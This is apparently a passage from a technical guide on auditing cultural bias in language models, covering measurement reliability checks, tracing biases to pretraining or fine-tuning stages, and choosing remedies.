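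Tan and colleagues attribute the benefit to psychological flow, a state of absorption in the task. But ChatGPT and ErnieBot differ in language skill and training data as well as in cultural outlook, so better local knowledge could also have contributed. The main lesson for auditors is to test the tasks people use a product for, because a skew that doesn't affect a global advertising slogan may spoil a plan for a neighbourhood shop.

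Auditors who find many skews have to decide which to investigate first, and a general panel of the public may be a poor guide. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 500 American adults pairs of cases and asked which case in each pair more deserved a review. In each case, a model playing people of different races, genders or political views had made different choices for different groups. Participants gave more weight to high stakes, such as those involving health, than to the size of the difference. They also often let a stereotype pass because it matched what they already believed. In one case, the model was more likely to set off an alarm on meeting a stranger when it played a woman than when it played a man. One participant objected that this portrayed women as too fearful, and another thought it realistic. An auditor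 who finds that a model treats Nigerian users differently should therefore ask Nigerians whether it matters.

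## Checking that the measurement is sound

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what the auditor says it measures. A test can be reliable without being valid. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality questionnaire that included opposing statements such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Five of the models answered every item with the same number. They would probably do so again if retested, but their scores don't measure personality.

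An unreliable test can't be valid, because its results are too unstable to interpret. Auditors therefore start by changing details that shouldn't matter and checking whether the score changes. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five leading models of the time this way, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using survey questions and a hiring task. Several studies from 2026 tested newer models or separated the sources of error.

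### Repeating and rewording the questions

Chatbots normally choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Many audits, including DiSCo, turn off this randomness, which makes the results more consistent but less typical of what users see.

In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) compared the answers of four small open models with those of people in different countries, using 143 questions from the World Values Survey. The score was the average squared difference between a model's answers and a country's average answers, both scaled from 0 to 1. On this scale, the United States and Britain differ by 0.009, and Germany and Iran by 0.069. When a Mistral model explained its reasoning before answering, it differed from American answers by 0.022 with random sampling and 0.188 without it. Changing this one setting could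 therefore make the model appear either about as close to Americans as another Western country is, or much further from them than Iran is from Germany. The sampled scores needed about 100 runs to settle, but most of the earlier studies that Libovický reviewed had used between one and ten.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly adds little information when its randomness is set to the minimum. Didenko and colleagues asked most of their 20 models each GYROval scenario 30 times at this setting, and a typical model gave the same answer about 99.5% of the time. The 6,750 answers from each of these models therefore carry about as much information as 225 independent ones.

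Rewording often matters more than repetition. Nguyen and Ahmad asked the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map under 30 different instructions, which varied in tone and in phrases such as "average human being". Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable changed under 25 of the 29 alternatives to the reference instruction, though usually not by much on the ten-point scale. To judge whether such changes matter, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

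ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across wordings) ÷ spread between models

Each spread is a standard deviation. A ratio above 1 means the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

Suppose an auditor asks a model how justifiable divorce is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), using three wordings three times each.

| | Answers | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
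| Wording A | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Wording B | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Wording C | 7, 8, 9 | 8 | 1 |

The variance within each wording is 1, so the standard deviation across repeats is also 1. The three averages have a variance of 4, so the standard deviation across wordings is 2, ignoring the small amount of repeat noise left in the averages. If the average answers of different models have a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is (1 + 2) ÷ 2 = 1.5.

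The same figures show how to spend a budget of 100 requests. With W wordings and R repeats of each, the typical error in the model's average answer is:

error = √(4/W + 1/(W × R))

Repeating a question in the same wording does not remove the effect of that wording. If answers vary with a standard deviation of 2 between wordings and 1 between repeats of the same wording, asking one wording 100 times gives a standard error of √4.01, or about 2.0. Asking ten wordings ten times each takes the same number of queries and gives √0.41, or about 0.64.

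Nguyen and Ahmad found that the ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 valid pairs of model and question. The abortion question was the least reliable. Larger models were not always more stable, since GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on two. The researchers recommend excluding questions with a ratio above 1 from claims about culture. That seems too strict for an audit that averages over many wordings, as Tao and colleagues did for their original map, because the ratio describes a single run. The ratio also depends on which models the auditor includes. If every model gave nearly the same answer, slight noise would push the ratio above 1, even if that answer were far from public opinion in most countries.

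Auditors should vary the instructions around a survey question but keep the question's original wording. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, the median ratio for that question rose from 0.95 to 1.45.

### Reordering the options and changing the scale

Khan and colleagues took 180 survey questions with answers from people in 15 countries and changed only the format. In one test they reversed the options, so that "very important" moved from number 1 to number 4. In another they asked for the full text of an option instead of its number. Both changes significantly altered the answers of all five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

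On a four-point question, 0.114 is only about a third of a step. But national averages are often close together, so even small formatting effects can obscure differences between countries. Countries probably differ by much more on some subjects, such as religion, so an audit limited to those subjects could tolerate more error.

One cause of such shifts is that models can favour a particular position or label. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the same slot up to 91.67% of the time. DiSCo rotated its options to counter this, but GYROval kept them in a fixed order. The secular or emancipative choice came second in 129 of the 141 GYROval scenarios that a program could classify. Emancipative choices favour autonomy over obedience. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore look more secular and emancipative than it is. A pilot study found no substantial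 order effect, but its surviving records don't include the number of scenarios, the models or the size of any effect.

For questions with no right answer, the auditor can run each question with its two options in both orders, then report how often the model's choice changed and how often it chose the second slot. Suppose a model picks the same option in both orders on 80 of 100 questions and picks whichever option comes second on the other 20. Its choice changed on 20% of questions, and it chose the second slot in (80 + 40) ÷ 200 = 60% of runs. A model with no preference for either slot would choose the second in 50% of runs.

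Khan and colleagues tested the scale with a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, producing 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions of culture. The five models then rated the letters. Switching between four, five and six rating options significantly changed the ratings on five dimensions, though the effects were small. Asking the models to give reasons changed the ratings on three dimensions, sometimes by a large amount. Changing the model's role between hiring manager, career coach and job applicant also changed the ratings on three. This last result is weaker evidence of instability, since an applicant and a manager may reasonably want different things from a letter. GPT-4o may also have made one letter in a pair better written than the other, as well as more individualist.

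The effect of reasoning seems to depend on the test. In GYROval, five models chose the same option with and without reasoning 90% to 97% of the time.

Some models also tend to agree, or disagree, with whatever statement they see. An auditor can detect this by including statements with opposite meanings. On a scale from 1 to 5, let F be the model's average agreement with statements such as "adult children must care for their parents", and R its average agreement with opposites such as "adult children owe their parents no care". Meyer and colleagues separate the attitude from the response bias as follows:

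attitude = 3 + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

A model that answers 4 to both statements has an attitude score of 3, the neutral midpoint, and a bias of 1. An audit that used only the first statement would have reported a strong sense of family duty. On the personality questionnaire, this bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Commercial models showed less of this bias than open ones, but even GPT-5.4's profile shifted substantially between the two kinds of statement. The study covered personality and attitudes to risk, so the bias could account for a different share of the variation in a survey of cultural values.

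Opposite statements can also cause scoring errors, because the auditor has to reverse the scores for one set before combining them. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer a workplace survey as if they were particular Lithuanian employees. A follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), found that the original analysis had reversed the human scores for 13 statements but not the models' scores, and had used an index that measured the wrong thing. GPT-5.4-mini's shift towards agreement was 1.29 on that index and 0.21 human standard deviations on the corrected one, though the two figures are not on the same scale. Scoring a few invented respondents by hand before the audit would catch mistakes like these.

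### Allowing a neutral answer

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Their prompts made the model choose between saving people in one country and people in another. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, using every pair of 11 countries in both orders. With four options and no midpoint, the model again favoured some countries. When they added "no preference" as a fifth option, the model chose it in every comparison.

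Given this result, an auditor shouldn't describe the ranking as a preference that GPT-4o expresses whenever someone asks. The forced choices may still be meaningful, though. Training may have taught the model to give the neutral answer to sensitive questions, and the lean could reappear in a product that has to rank people, such as one that prioritizes requests for aid. An auditor should run both versions and rely on the one closer to how the product will be used.

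Audits need to count refusals separately. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that recording a model's repeated refusals as zero variation would make the model look perfectly reliable on questions it never answered.

### Changing the language

If a score changes with the language, the cause may be the model or the translation. An auditor can distinguish between them by commissioning two independent translations into the same language. If the scores from these two translations differ as much as the scores from the two languages, the translation is the likely cause.

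The language of a test affects models' answers more in some tests than in others. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė switched their workplace survey between Lithuanian and English, answers moved by an average of 0.26 points on a five-point scale. Didenko and colleagues gave 11 models the GYROval scenarios in English and Russian, and answers moved by an average of about 3% of the scale. In their earlier study, changing the language had often mattered more than changing the model. They attribute the smaller effect mainly to replacing short questions about attitudes with fuller scenarios, but the newer study also used different models and a different theory of values.

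A quick way to check translated questions is to compare their lengths with the originals. The Russian scenarios had 0.89 times as many words as the English ones on average, but one had only 0.31 times as many. A speaker of both languages should check such a scenario for missing text.

### Trying a second task

The changes so far test reliability. To test validity, the auditor has to measure the same value in another way and see whether the results agree. If survey answers suggest that a model ranks independence above family duty, its advice to the eldest child should tend to favor independence too.

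Results from different tasks often agree poorly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that direct questions and scenarios about the same traits ranked the models in unrelated orders. The study measured traits designed for language models, such as boldness and verbosity, rather than cultural values.

GYROval aims to be a sturdier test of values. It crosses seven subjects, such as family and work, with four roles for the model and eight aspects of value, so that an auditor can vary one at a time. Didenko and colleagues measured how well the models' rankings agreed across roles, where 1 means identical rankings and chance would give about 0.25. Agreement was 0.74 for obedient versus emancipative values and 0.51 for religious versus secular ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed in the top two in every role, but T-Lite moved from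 19th place to 4th. The scores changed even more clearly than the rankings. On average, the models chose the secular or emancipative option 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour and 57% of the time when acting as an agent.

An auditor can use GYROval to say that one model is clearly more secular than another if the two are far apart in the ranking, but not to say that a model is "80% emancipative" or to rank models in the middle of the table. GYROval also used a single prompt template, so its results are more robust to changes of role and subject than to changes of wording.

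Khan and colleagues tested whether results on a few dimensions of culture predict the rest. They grouped 65 countries by their scores on all six of Hofstede's dimensions, then by their scores on fewer. With only one or two dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six little better than chance. This was true of real survey data as well as models' answers, so the problem applies to narrow questionnaires in general. An auditor who has tested only attitudes to authority should not describe the result as a model's "cultural alignment".

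### Checking the judge with local people

Audits of advice and stories often rely on model judges. These judges can agree with each other and still share a bias, so the auditor needs scores from people who know the culture.

An auditor can draw about 100 answers for each culture and have at least three local readers score each one, using the same instructions as the judge. Neither the readers nor the judge should know which model wrote an answer. The judge should also not see the country's name unless the answer mentions it, since the name could prompt a stereotype. The auditor then compares how closely the judge agrees with the readers to how closely the readers agree with one another. If the readers disagree widely, the instructions may be unclear or the culture may be divided on the question, and no judge can match them closely.

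The auditor should report the average difference between the judge's scores and the readers' scores for each culture, as well as the correlation. Suppose a judge scores every Nigerian answer 0.5 points more individualist than Nigerian readers do, but matches German readers exactly. Its correlation with the Nigerian readers could still be perfect, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change a correlation. Yet the audit would report a false gap of 0.5 points between the two countries.

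Published evidence on this step is thin. The 25-model audit mentioned above collected 906 human ratings on 300 of its 2,500 samples, and the raters agreed only modestly.

### Why middling answers look close to every country

Suppose four countries average 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0 on a five-point question. A model that always answers 3 is 0.75 points away from them on average. A model that always answers 2 matches the first country exactly but is 1.0 points away on average. By this measure, the first model looks better aligned with the world, although it matches no country and never adapts its answer to the country.

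Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, found this problem in ten models that they told to answer for 20 countries. Whatever the country, the models' scores stayed close to the middle of nearly every dimension. India appeared to be the best-matched country, but only because Indian scores were already close to the global average. Their remedy is to divide a country's distance from the global average by the model's distance from the country:

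deviation ratio = distance from country to global average ÷ distance from model to country

A model that gave the global average for every country would always score 1, so only a ratio above 1 is evidence of adaptation. The United States scored 1.99, and Germany, Japan, India and Spain scored between 1.02 and 1.13. The other 15 countries scored below 1, with Bangladesh the lowest at 0.59. For these countries, the global average would have been a better guess than the models' attempts to answer as local people. The ratio is unreliable for a country very close to the global average, such as India, because it divides one small number by another.

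A model can match a country's average answers without matching the correlations between its people's answers. For example, people who want religion to have a larger role in society may also be more likely to want mothers of young children to stay at home. Libovický treated each run of a model as one respondent and compared the pattern of correlations between questions with the patterns in human survey data. The Mistral setup that came closest to American averages was 1.62 away from the American pattern, while any two countries were only 0.64 to 0.95 apart. The model's answers were more strongly correlated than people's, possibly in part because all the questions were asked in one conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers.

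National averages also complicate Khan and colleagues' test of cultural prompting. They told models to answer as a typical person from each of 15 countries and measured how far the answers were from human ones. The average distance between models and people was 6.14 times the average distance between people of different countries. Giving the models example answers and optimising the prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94. By this measure, the public of another country would still represent a country's opinions better than a prompted model.

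The comparison probably overstates how far the models are from human opinion. The human data are national averages, which fall towards the middle because people disagree, while a model with its randomness switched off picks a definite option. A single real respondent would also be far from the national average. Libovický found that sampling many answers usually brought the models closer to survey averages, which supports this explanation. Auditors should compare a national average with the average of many model answers, or a single model answer with individual respondents.

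### Whether the surveys themselves compare

Comparing a model with several countries assumes that the survey questions mean the same thing in each. If "obedience" suggests good manners in one country and submission in another, the same answer expresses two different values. Researchers call a measure invariant if it works the same way across populations. They usually test this by checking whether questions meant to measure one value relate to each other the same way in every country.

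Some well-known measures are not equivalent across countries. One is the emancipative values index, which the political scientist Christian Welzel devised to measure support for personal freedom and equality. GYROval borrows the index's categories. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which only the index's "pro-choice" part was equivalent across countries.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance*, reply that failing the test is often an arithmetic result of answer scales having fixed ends. If nearly everyone in a country gives the lowest answer, little variation is left and the correlations between questions can weaken, even if people everywhere understand the questions identically. Welzel, in *Measurement Equivalence*, proposes judging an index by whether similar scores go with similar results on other variables in different countries. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues,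 in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, respond that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. They argue that Welzel's side defines a value as the sum of the answers to its questions without enough justification, and should instead treat it as an underlying attitude that the answers reflect.

Welzel's arithmetic is a good reason not to discard a survey just because it fails the test, but it doesn't show that people understood the questions the same way. His alternative is also of little help to auditors of language models. A country's score may predict other facts about that country, but the studies described earlier found only weak links between the values models state and the choices they make. An auditor can reduce the risk of misreading the results by reporting individual questions as well as the combined index, and by asking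 local readers what each question means to them.

### What the auditor may claim

| Check | If the finding holds | If the finding changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs | It describes this model version at these settings | Collect more answers and report the range |
| Reword | It does not depend on one phrasing | Report the average and spread, and claim a direction only if nearly all wordings agree |
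| Reorder options | Position does not explain it | Average over all orders, and make no claim about differences smaller than the shift |
| Change the scale | It does not depend on one answer format | Report each format, and claim only what they have in common |
| Allow a neutral answer | The model expresses the preference even when it can decline | Limit the claim to uses that force a choice |
| Change the language | It applies to the languages tested | Report each language separately |
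| Use a second task | It extends to that kind of task | Describe it as a finding about survey answers, not conduct |
| Compare the judge with local people | The judge can score similar answers from that culture | Use human scores, or withdraw the comparison |

An audit can show the direction of a bias even when it can't measure the size reliably. If a model scores from 3.5 to 4.5 for individualism depending on how the questions are worded, the auditor can say that it leans individualist but not that it is more individualist than a country at 4.0.

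Khan and colleagues recommend that auditors register their plans in advance and have someone else try to overturn the results. That person should be free to make any change a reasonable auditor might have made, such as adding a neutral option or reversing the scale. If a change reverses the finding, the auditor should publish both results and say which format is closer to the way people use the product.

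## Finding which training stage caused the bias

Once a finding has passed these checks, the developer needs to know which training stage to change. If a model overlooks Ethiopian breakfasts because its pretraining text rarely mentions them, a few new fine-tuning examples may teach it only a few dishes. If the omission came from the fine-tuning examples instead, collecting more web text would waste money.

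The weakest evidence of a cause is a correlation between a model's behaviour and some feature of its training data, such as how often a country is mentioned. Comparing versions of the model saved before and after each training stage is better because it shows the stage at which the behaviour changed, but each stage alters many things at once. The strongest test is to retrain the model with only the data changed and see whether its behaviour changes.

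### Tracing answers to documents

Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, developed a method called MEMOED to find out whether a model links an item with a culture because its pretraining text did. They applied it to OLMo-7B, an open model whose pretraining text is searchable. For each of 110 cultures, the model completed sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" 300 times, and did the same for clothing. A second model extracted the foods and clothes from the answers. MEMOED then processes each item as follows:

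1. List the cultures for which the model produced the item, and find every pretraining document that contains it.
2. For each culture, calculate a ratio for each document: log₂(mentions of this culture ÷ mentions of all other cultures).
3. Count the document for that culture if the ratio is at least 0 and the culture and item appear within 2,048 tokens of each other, which is the most text the model reads at once. If the ratio is between −1 and 0, count the document only if the two appear within two sentences of each other.
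4. Divide the number of documents counted for the culture by the number that contain the item. The result is the culture's contribution score.
5. Standardise the scores across the listed cultures to get z-scores. Class the item as memorised for any culture with a z-score of at least 2.6.

Suppose the model suggests an invented dumpling, "talva", for ten cultures, and 1,000 documents mention it. One document names Culture A six times and other cultures three times. Its ratio is log₂(6/3) = 1, so it counts for A if talva appears close enough. A second document names A three times and the others four times. Its ratio is −0.42, so it counts for A only if A and talva are within two sentences of each other. A third names A once and the others five times. Its ratio is −2.3, so it doesn't count for A.

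The final count is 420 documents for Culture A and 20 for each of the other nine cultures. The second row of the table changes one assumption, so that people in neighbouring Culture B also eat talva.

| | Score for A | Score for B | Score for each other culture | Average | Standard deviation | z-score for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents link talva to A | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 3.0 |
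| Documents link talva to A and B | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 2.0 |

In the first row, A's z-score is (0.42 − 0.06) ÷ 0.12 = 3.0, so MEMOED classes talva as memorised for A. In the second, A and B both score 2.0, and MEMOED classes it as memorised for neither, although the documents link it strongly to both. The method may therefore miss dishes that neighbouring countries share. It also can never class an item produced for six or seven cultures as memorised, because the highest possible z-score among n cultures is √(n − 1), which is only 2.45 for seven. For five or fewer cultures, Li and colleagues instead choose the culture with the highest contribution score, provided it exceeds 1/110. An auditor should look at the contribution scores as well as the final label.

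MEMOED traced 46% of food items and 26% of clothing items to memorised associations between the item and a culture, counting each item once however often the model produced it. Memorised items made up only about 4% of all answers on food and 0.8% on clothing. Most answers named things such as chicken or jeans, which the model suggested for at least half of the 110 cultures. The model also attributed items from well-documented cultures to others, for example by naming kimonos as Korean clothing.

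Cultures that appeared in more documents had more memorised items, with a correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Only 45 of the 110 cultures had any memorised clothing. This evidence is correlational, because MEMOED counts documents and doesn't test whether the model would answer differently without them. The same limit applies to Sahu and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning data has less cultural content than pretraining data.

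### Why more text may not be enough

Two studies of Arabic suggest that training a model on more text in a culture's language does not always fix its poor knowledge of that culture.

In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) built a test called CAMeL from names, foods, places and other items associated with Arab or Western culture. They took Arabic social media posts in which only an Arab item would make sense, removed the item, and compared the probabilities that models gave to Arab and Western replacements. A model that used the context correctly would almost never give the Western item a higher probability. The models did so in roughly 40% to 65% of comparisons, and even those trained only on Arabic did so often.

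One reason language models show a Western bias in Arabic is that much Arabic text is about the West. Naous and colleagues trained a separate model on each of six Arabic collections. These models only count sequences of up to four words, so differences between them must come from the text. Arabic Wikipedia produced the strongest Western bias, followed by international news and general web pages. Local news and tweets produced the weakest. The researchers note that many Arabic Wikipedia articles cover Western subjects, and suggest that machine translation brings Western content into the web pages. A developer who filters Arabic pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia could therefore make the bias worse.

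*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) introduced CAMeL-2, which expanded the collection to 58,086 items and added English versions. Naous and Xu gave models a passage in Arabic or English and asked them to pick out the item, such as the name of a town. The table shows the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

| | Arab items, in Arabic | Western items, in Arabic | Arab items, in English | Western items, in English |
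|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Women's names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Sports clubs | 68.6% | 79.0% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| Food | 84.1% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 98.2% |

The gap between Western and Arab places was 15 points in Arabic and about 1 point in English. Food was an exception, with a slightly larger gap in English than in Arabic. Missing knowledge can't easily explain the gap for places, because the answer was in the passage and the model found the same places in English.

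Naous and Xu attribute much of the difference to words with several meanings. The name of the dish "makloube" is also the Arabic word for "flipped", whereas "lasagna" has only one meaning in Arabic. Among the most common Arab place names, the largest models found barely 70% of those with another meaning, compared with nearly 90% of those without one. Some names also match words in other languages that use the Arabic script. For example, the name of one Moroccan town is spelled the same as the Farsi word for "weight".

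Tokenisation can add to the confusion. Tokenisers usually merge letters that often occur together, so a common word becomes a single token while a rare name is split into several. If "makloube" is a single token, the dish and the adjective enter the model as the same unit, and the model has to use context to tell them apart. Models did worst on names of Arab places that were a single token, especially when the word had another meaning. Models with very large Arabic vocabularies, which turn more words into single tokens, also did badly on these names, but this is weak evidence about the effect of vocabulary size because the models differed in other ways.

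Adding ordinary Arabic text might therefore do little to improve how models handle "makloube", since most of the new sentences could use the word to mean "flipped". Adding sentences that clearly use it for the dish seems more promising. More text would probably help with rare items, because models also struggled with names and foods that appeared fewer than ten times in a large web collection. An auditor should find out whether a model is struggling with ambiguous words or rare ones before recommending more data.

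### Comparing saved versions of a model

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues looked for causes in two ways using CROQ, their test of which countries a model names, and the results seem to conflict. Across 24 languages, the number of countries named closely tracked the language's share of Common Crawl (rank correlation 0.843), with an average of 157 places named in English and 38 in Amharic. This suggests that pretraining text matters. But when the researchers tested successive versions of OLMo-2-7B in English, the largest change came with supervised fine-tuning.

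| OLMo-2-7B | Places named | Entropy (0 to 1) | Mentions of the United States | Mentions of Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 102 | 0.84 | 97 | 64 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 151 | 0.63 | 520 | 130 |
| Final model | 158 | 0.64 | 566 | 163 |

Both results can be true because the correlation compares languages in finished models, while the table compares stages in one language. The correlation also uses the number of places named, which rose after fine-tuning, whereas entropy, which measures how evenly answers are spread across places, fell because many more answers named the United States. Pretraining text may largely determine how many countries a model can discuss in a language, and fine-tuning may largely determine which ones it names first.

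The correlation has other possible explanations. Languages with more web text, such as English, French and Spanish, are often spoken in more countries, and developers probably have more fine-tuning data for them.

The fall in entropy is more convincing because it recurred in other models. Entropy fell after supervised fine-tuning in all four OLMo models tested, and the finished model had lower entropy than its base model in seven of eight other pairs. The exception was Gemma-2-9B, where entropy rose from 0.70 to 0.71. However, the favoured country varied. In OLMo-3-7B, fine-tuning raised mentions of Japan from 35 to 395 and mentions of the United States only from 186 to 212.

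These comparisons were all in English, so they can't show whether fine-tuning has the same effect on answers in Hausa or Korean. The base models also needed a different prompt, with four example questions and answers, two of which named a country. The researchers discarded any reply that repeated those countries. The OLMo-3-7B base model gave no usable place for 608 of the 1,320 questions, compared with 85 after fine-tuning. Three finished OLMo models still favoured the United States and Japan when given the base-model prompt, so the prompt probably doesn't explain the whole change.

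Stereotypes seem to appear much earlier. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 saved versions of models on pairs of sentences, such as one calling Italy full of "lazy" people and another calling it full of "diligent" people. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining and largely persisted through later training. So if a model stereotypes Italians and also sets most of its examples in the United States, the two faults may have different causes. However, the test measures the probability a model assigns to each sentence, and a finished chatbot could still avoid saying sentences it rates as probable.

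Once an audit has found the stage, it still has to find the cause within it. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) describes a non-cultural bias that appeared during preference training in one OLMo model but not in another that went through the same stages. The first model's preference data ranked chat answers, while the other's ranked reasoning on problems, so the data is a more likely cause than the training method. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), which found more bias and less varied output after post-training, calls this kind of comparison soft evidence and suggests keeping the pretraining fixed while trying many post-training recipes.

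### Retraining with changed data

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) gives a recipe for testing whether particular pretraining documents affect a model's behaviour. The auditor selects test questions on which the model shows the behaviour, finds the documents that might have caused it, and edits or replaces them. The auditor then restarts training from a version saved just before the model was trained on those documents, and compares the result with the version trained on the original text.

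An auditor could use MEMOED to find the documents that link talva to Culture A, remove the dish's name from them, and see whether the model suggests talva less often. If it does, the documents contributed to the link, though they may not be its only cause. If nothing changes, the model may have learned the link from earlier text, or MEMOED may have picked the wrong documents. Nadkarni and colleagues found in tests on factual knowledge and gender bias that existing ways of choosing documents did not fully explain what models had learned.

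Chance can also produce a difference between two training runs. Yahia and colleagues compared ten small models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. On one test, the overall stereotype score varied by 3.9 points between seeds, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4. A ten-point change in one category after a single retraining could therefore be noise, so an auditor needs to train several models on both the original and the edited data.

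The effect of removing a source is also hard to predict. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained with and without Reddit text. Removing it reduced gender stereotyping on two tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions.

Experiments on fine-tuning data need much less computing than experiments on pretraining data because they can start from a finished base model. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same base models on either WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, or Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks. They asked the models about contested topics and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of a small Llama model's answers by 38 percentage points. Alpaca hardly changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points. Since the base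 model was the same, the fine-tuning data must explain most of the difference.

Preference training on the UltraFeedback dataset usually changed the answers less, although one training method raised support on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets often express nearly the same values, which provides little signal for changing the model's values. Preference training could reshape those values when they used a dataset they had built so that the two answers clearly differed in values. An auditor who finds no change at this stage should check whether the paired answers in the training data expressed different values.

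To compare the influence of pretraining and fine-tuning, an auditor can cross two base models with two fine-tuning datasets. Suppose the advice from the four resulting models has these average scores for individualism, from 1 to 5:

| | Fine-tuning data 1 | Fine-tuning data 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model X | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Base model Y | 4.1 | 3.3 |

Changing the fine-tuning data moves the score by 0.8 points, while changing the base model moves it by only 0.1, so the developer should start with the fine-tuning data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used this design to study cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement) and found the opposite pattern, with models that shared pretraining resembling one another more than models that shared fine-tuning data. Cultural defaults may behave differently, so the auditor has to run the test on the fault being audited.

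### State media and answers about China

Waight, Yang and colleagues combined correlations with a training experiment in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in 2026. They asked models political questions about a country in its own language and in English, and checked which answer was more favourable to those in power. The original study covered 37 countries, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers describe a newer run with GPT-5.5 on 38 countries. The less open a country's media, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable.

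This correlation doesn't prove that state media caused the difference. People who fear punishment may also write more favourably about their government on private websites, and developers may do less post-training in some languages. The researchers therefore examined China in more detail. In a typical training collection based on Common Crawl, news produced by the Chinese state was 41 times as common as text from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Commercial models could reproduce passages from state-coordinated media, which suggests that the models had trained on those passages.

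The researchers then gave an open-weight model additional pretraining on state-coordinated documents. Before this training, when they asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the model answered yes. Afterwards it answered that China is a democracy and described the socialist system as a form of democracy. Adding more of these documents produced more pro-government answers, and the effect was stronger in Chinese than in English. ChatGPT and Claude also gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

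The experiment is good evidence that state media text can push a model's answers in this direction. It probably exaggerates the effect, because recently added text influences a model more than earlier text does, as the researchers acknowledge. The same documents might have much less effect if they were scattered through trillions of tokens of pretraining. The experiment also can't show how much of the difference in ChatGPT or Claude comes from state media, since only their developers could retrain those models without it.

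### Choosing the next test

Outsiders who audit a closed model can usually find only correlations, but they can use these to ask the developer to run a specific test.

| Pattern of evidence | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Few documents link a culture to its own items, and the model gives generic answers | Too little relevant pretraining text | Continue pretraining with and without added documents about those items |
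| A model fails on local names in the local language but recognises them in English | Words with several meanings, or tokenisation | Compare equally common names with one meaning and with several, then try a different tokenizer |
| A model trained only on the local language still prefers foreign items | Local-language text about other countries, including translations | Train small models on each source separately |
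| The base model has the bias and later versions keep it | Pretraining data | Edit the suspected documents and retrain from an earlier saved version, using several seeds |
| The bias appears after supervised fine-tuning | The example answers | Fine-tune the same base model on different examples |
| The bias appears after preference training | The answers on offer, or the judge's choices | Keep the prompts and replace first the answers, then the judge |
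| Answers favour a government more in its own language than in English | State-controlled text in that language | Continue pretraining on state media or on the same amount of independent text, and test both models in both languages |
| The bias appears only in the finished product | The system prompt | Run the same model with and without it |

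## Correcting the model

Changing a prompt takes minutes, while changing the pretraining data can require retraining the model. A developer should start with the easiest remedy that addresses the likely cause of the fault.

| Diagnosis | Remedy to try first | Main cost | Side effect to test for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows local customs but defaults to another country's | A prompt that makes it ask about the user's circumstances | Slightly longer conversations | Stereotyped answers |
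| It lacks facts that change often or that few pages record | Retrieval of local information | Searches, and upkeep of local sources | Errors copied from poor sources |
| The example answers favour one way of life | Fine-tuning on new examples | Local writers and some computing | Loss of other skills |
| The preference data offers little choice of values, or its judges favour one group | Preference training with new answers and raters | Many paid judgements | Majorities outvoting minorities |
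| The pretraining text has little about the culture | New pretraining data | Collecting text, and the most computing | The new sources' own slant |

### Naming a country in the prompt

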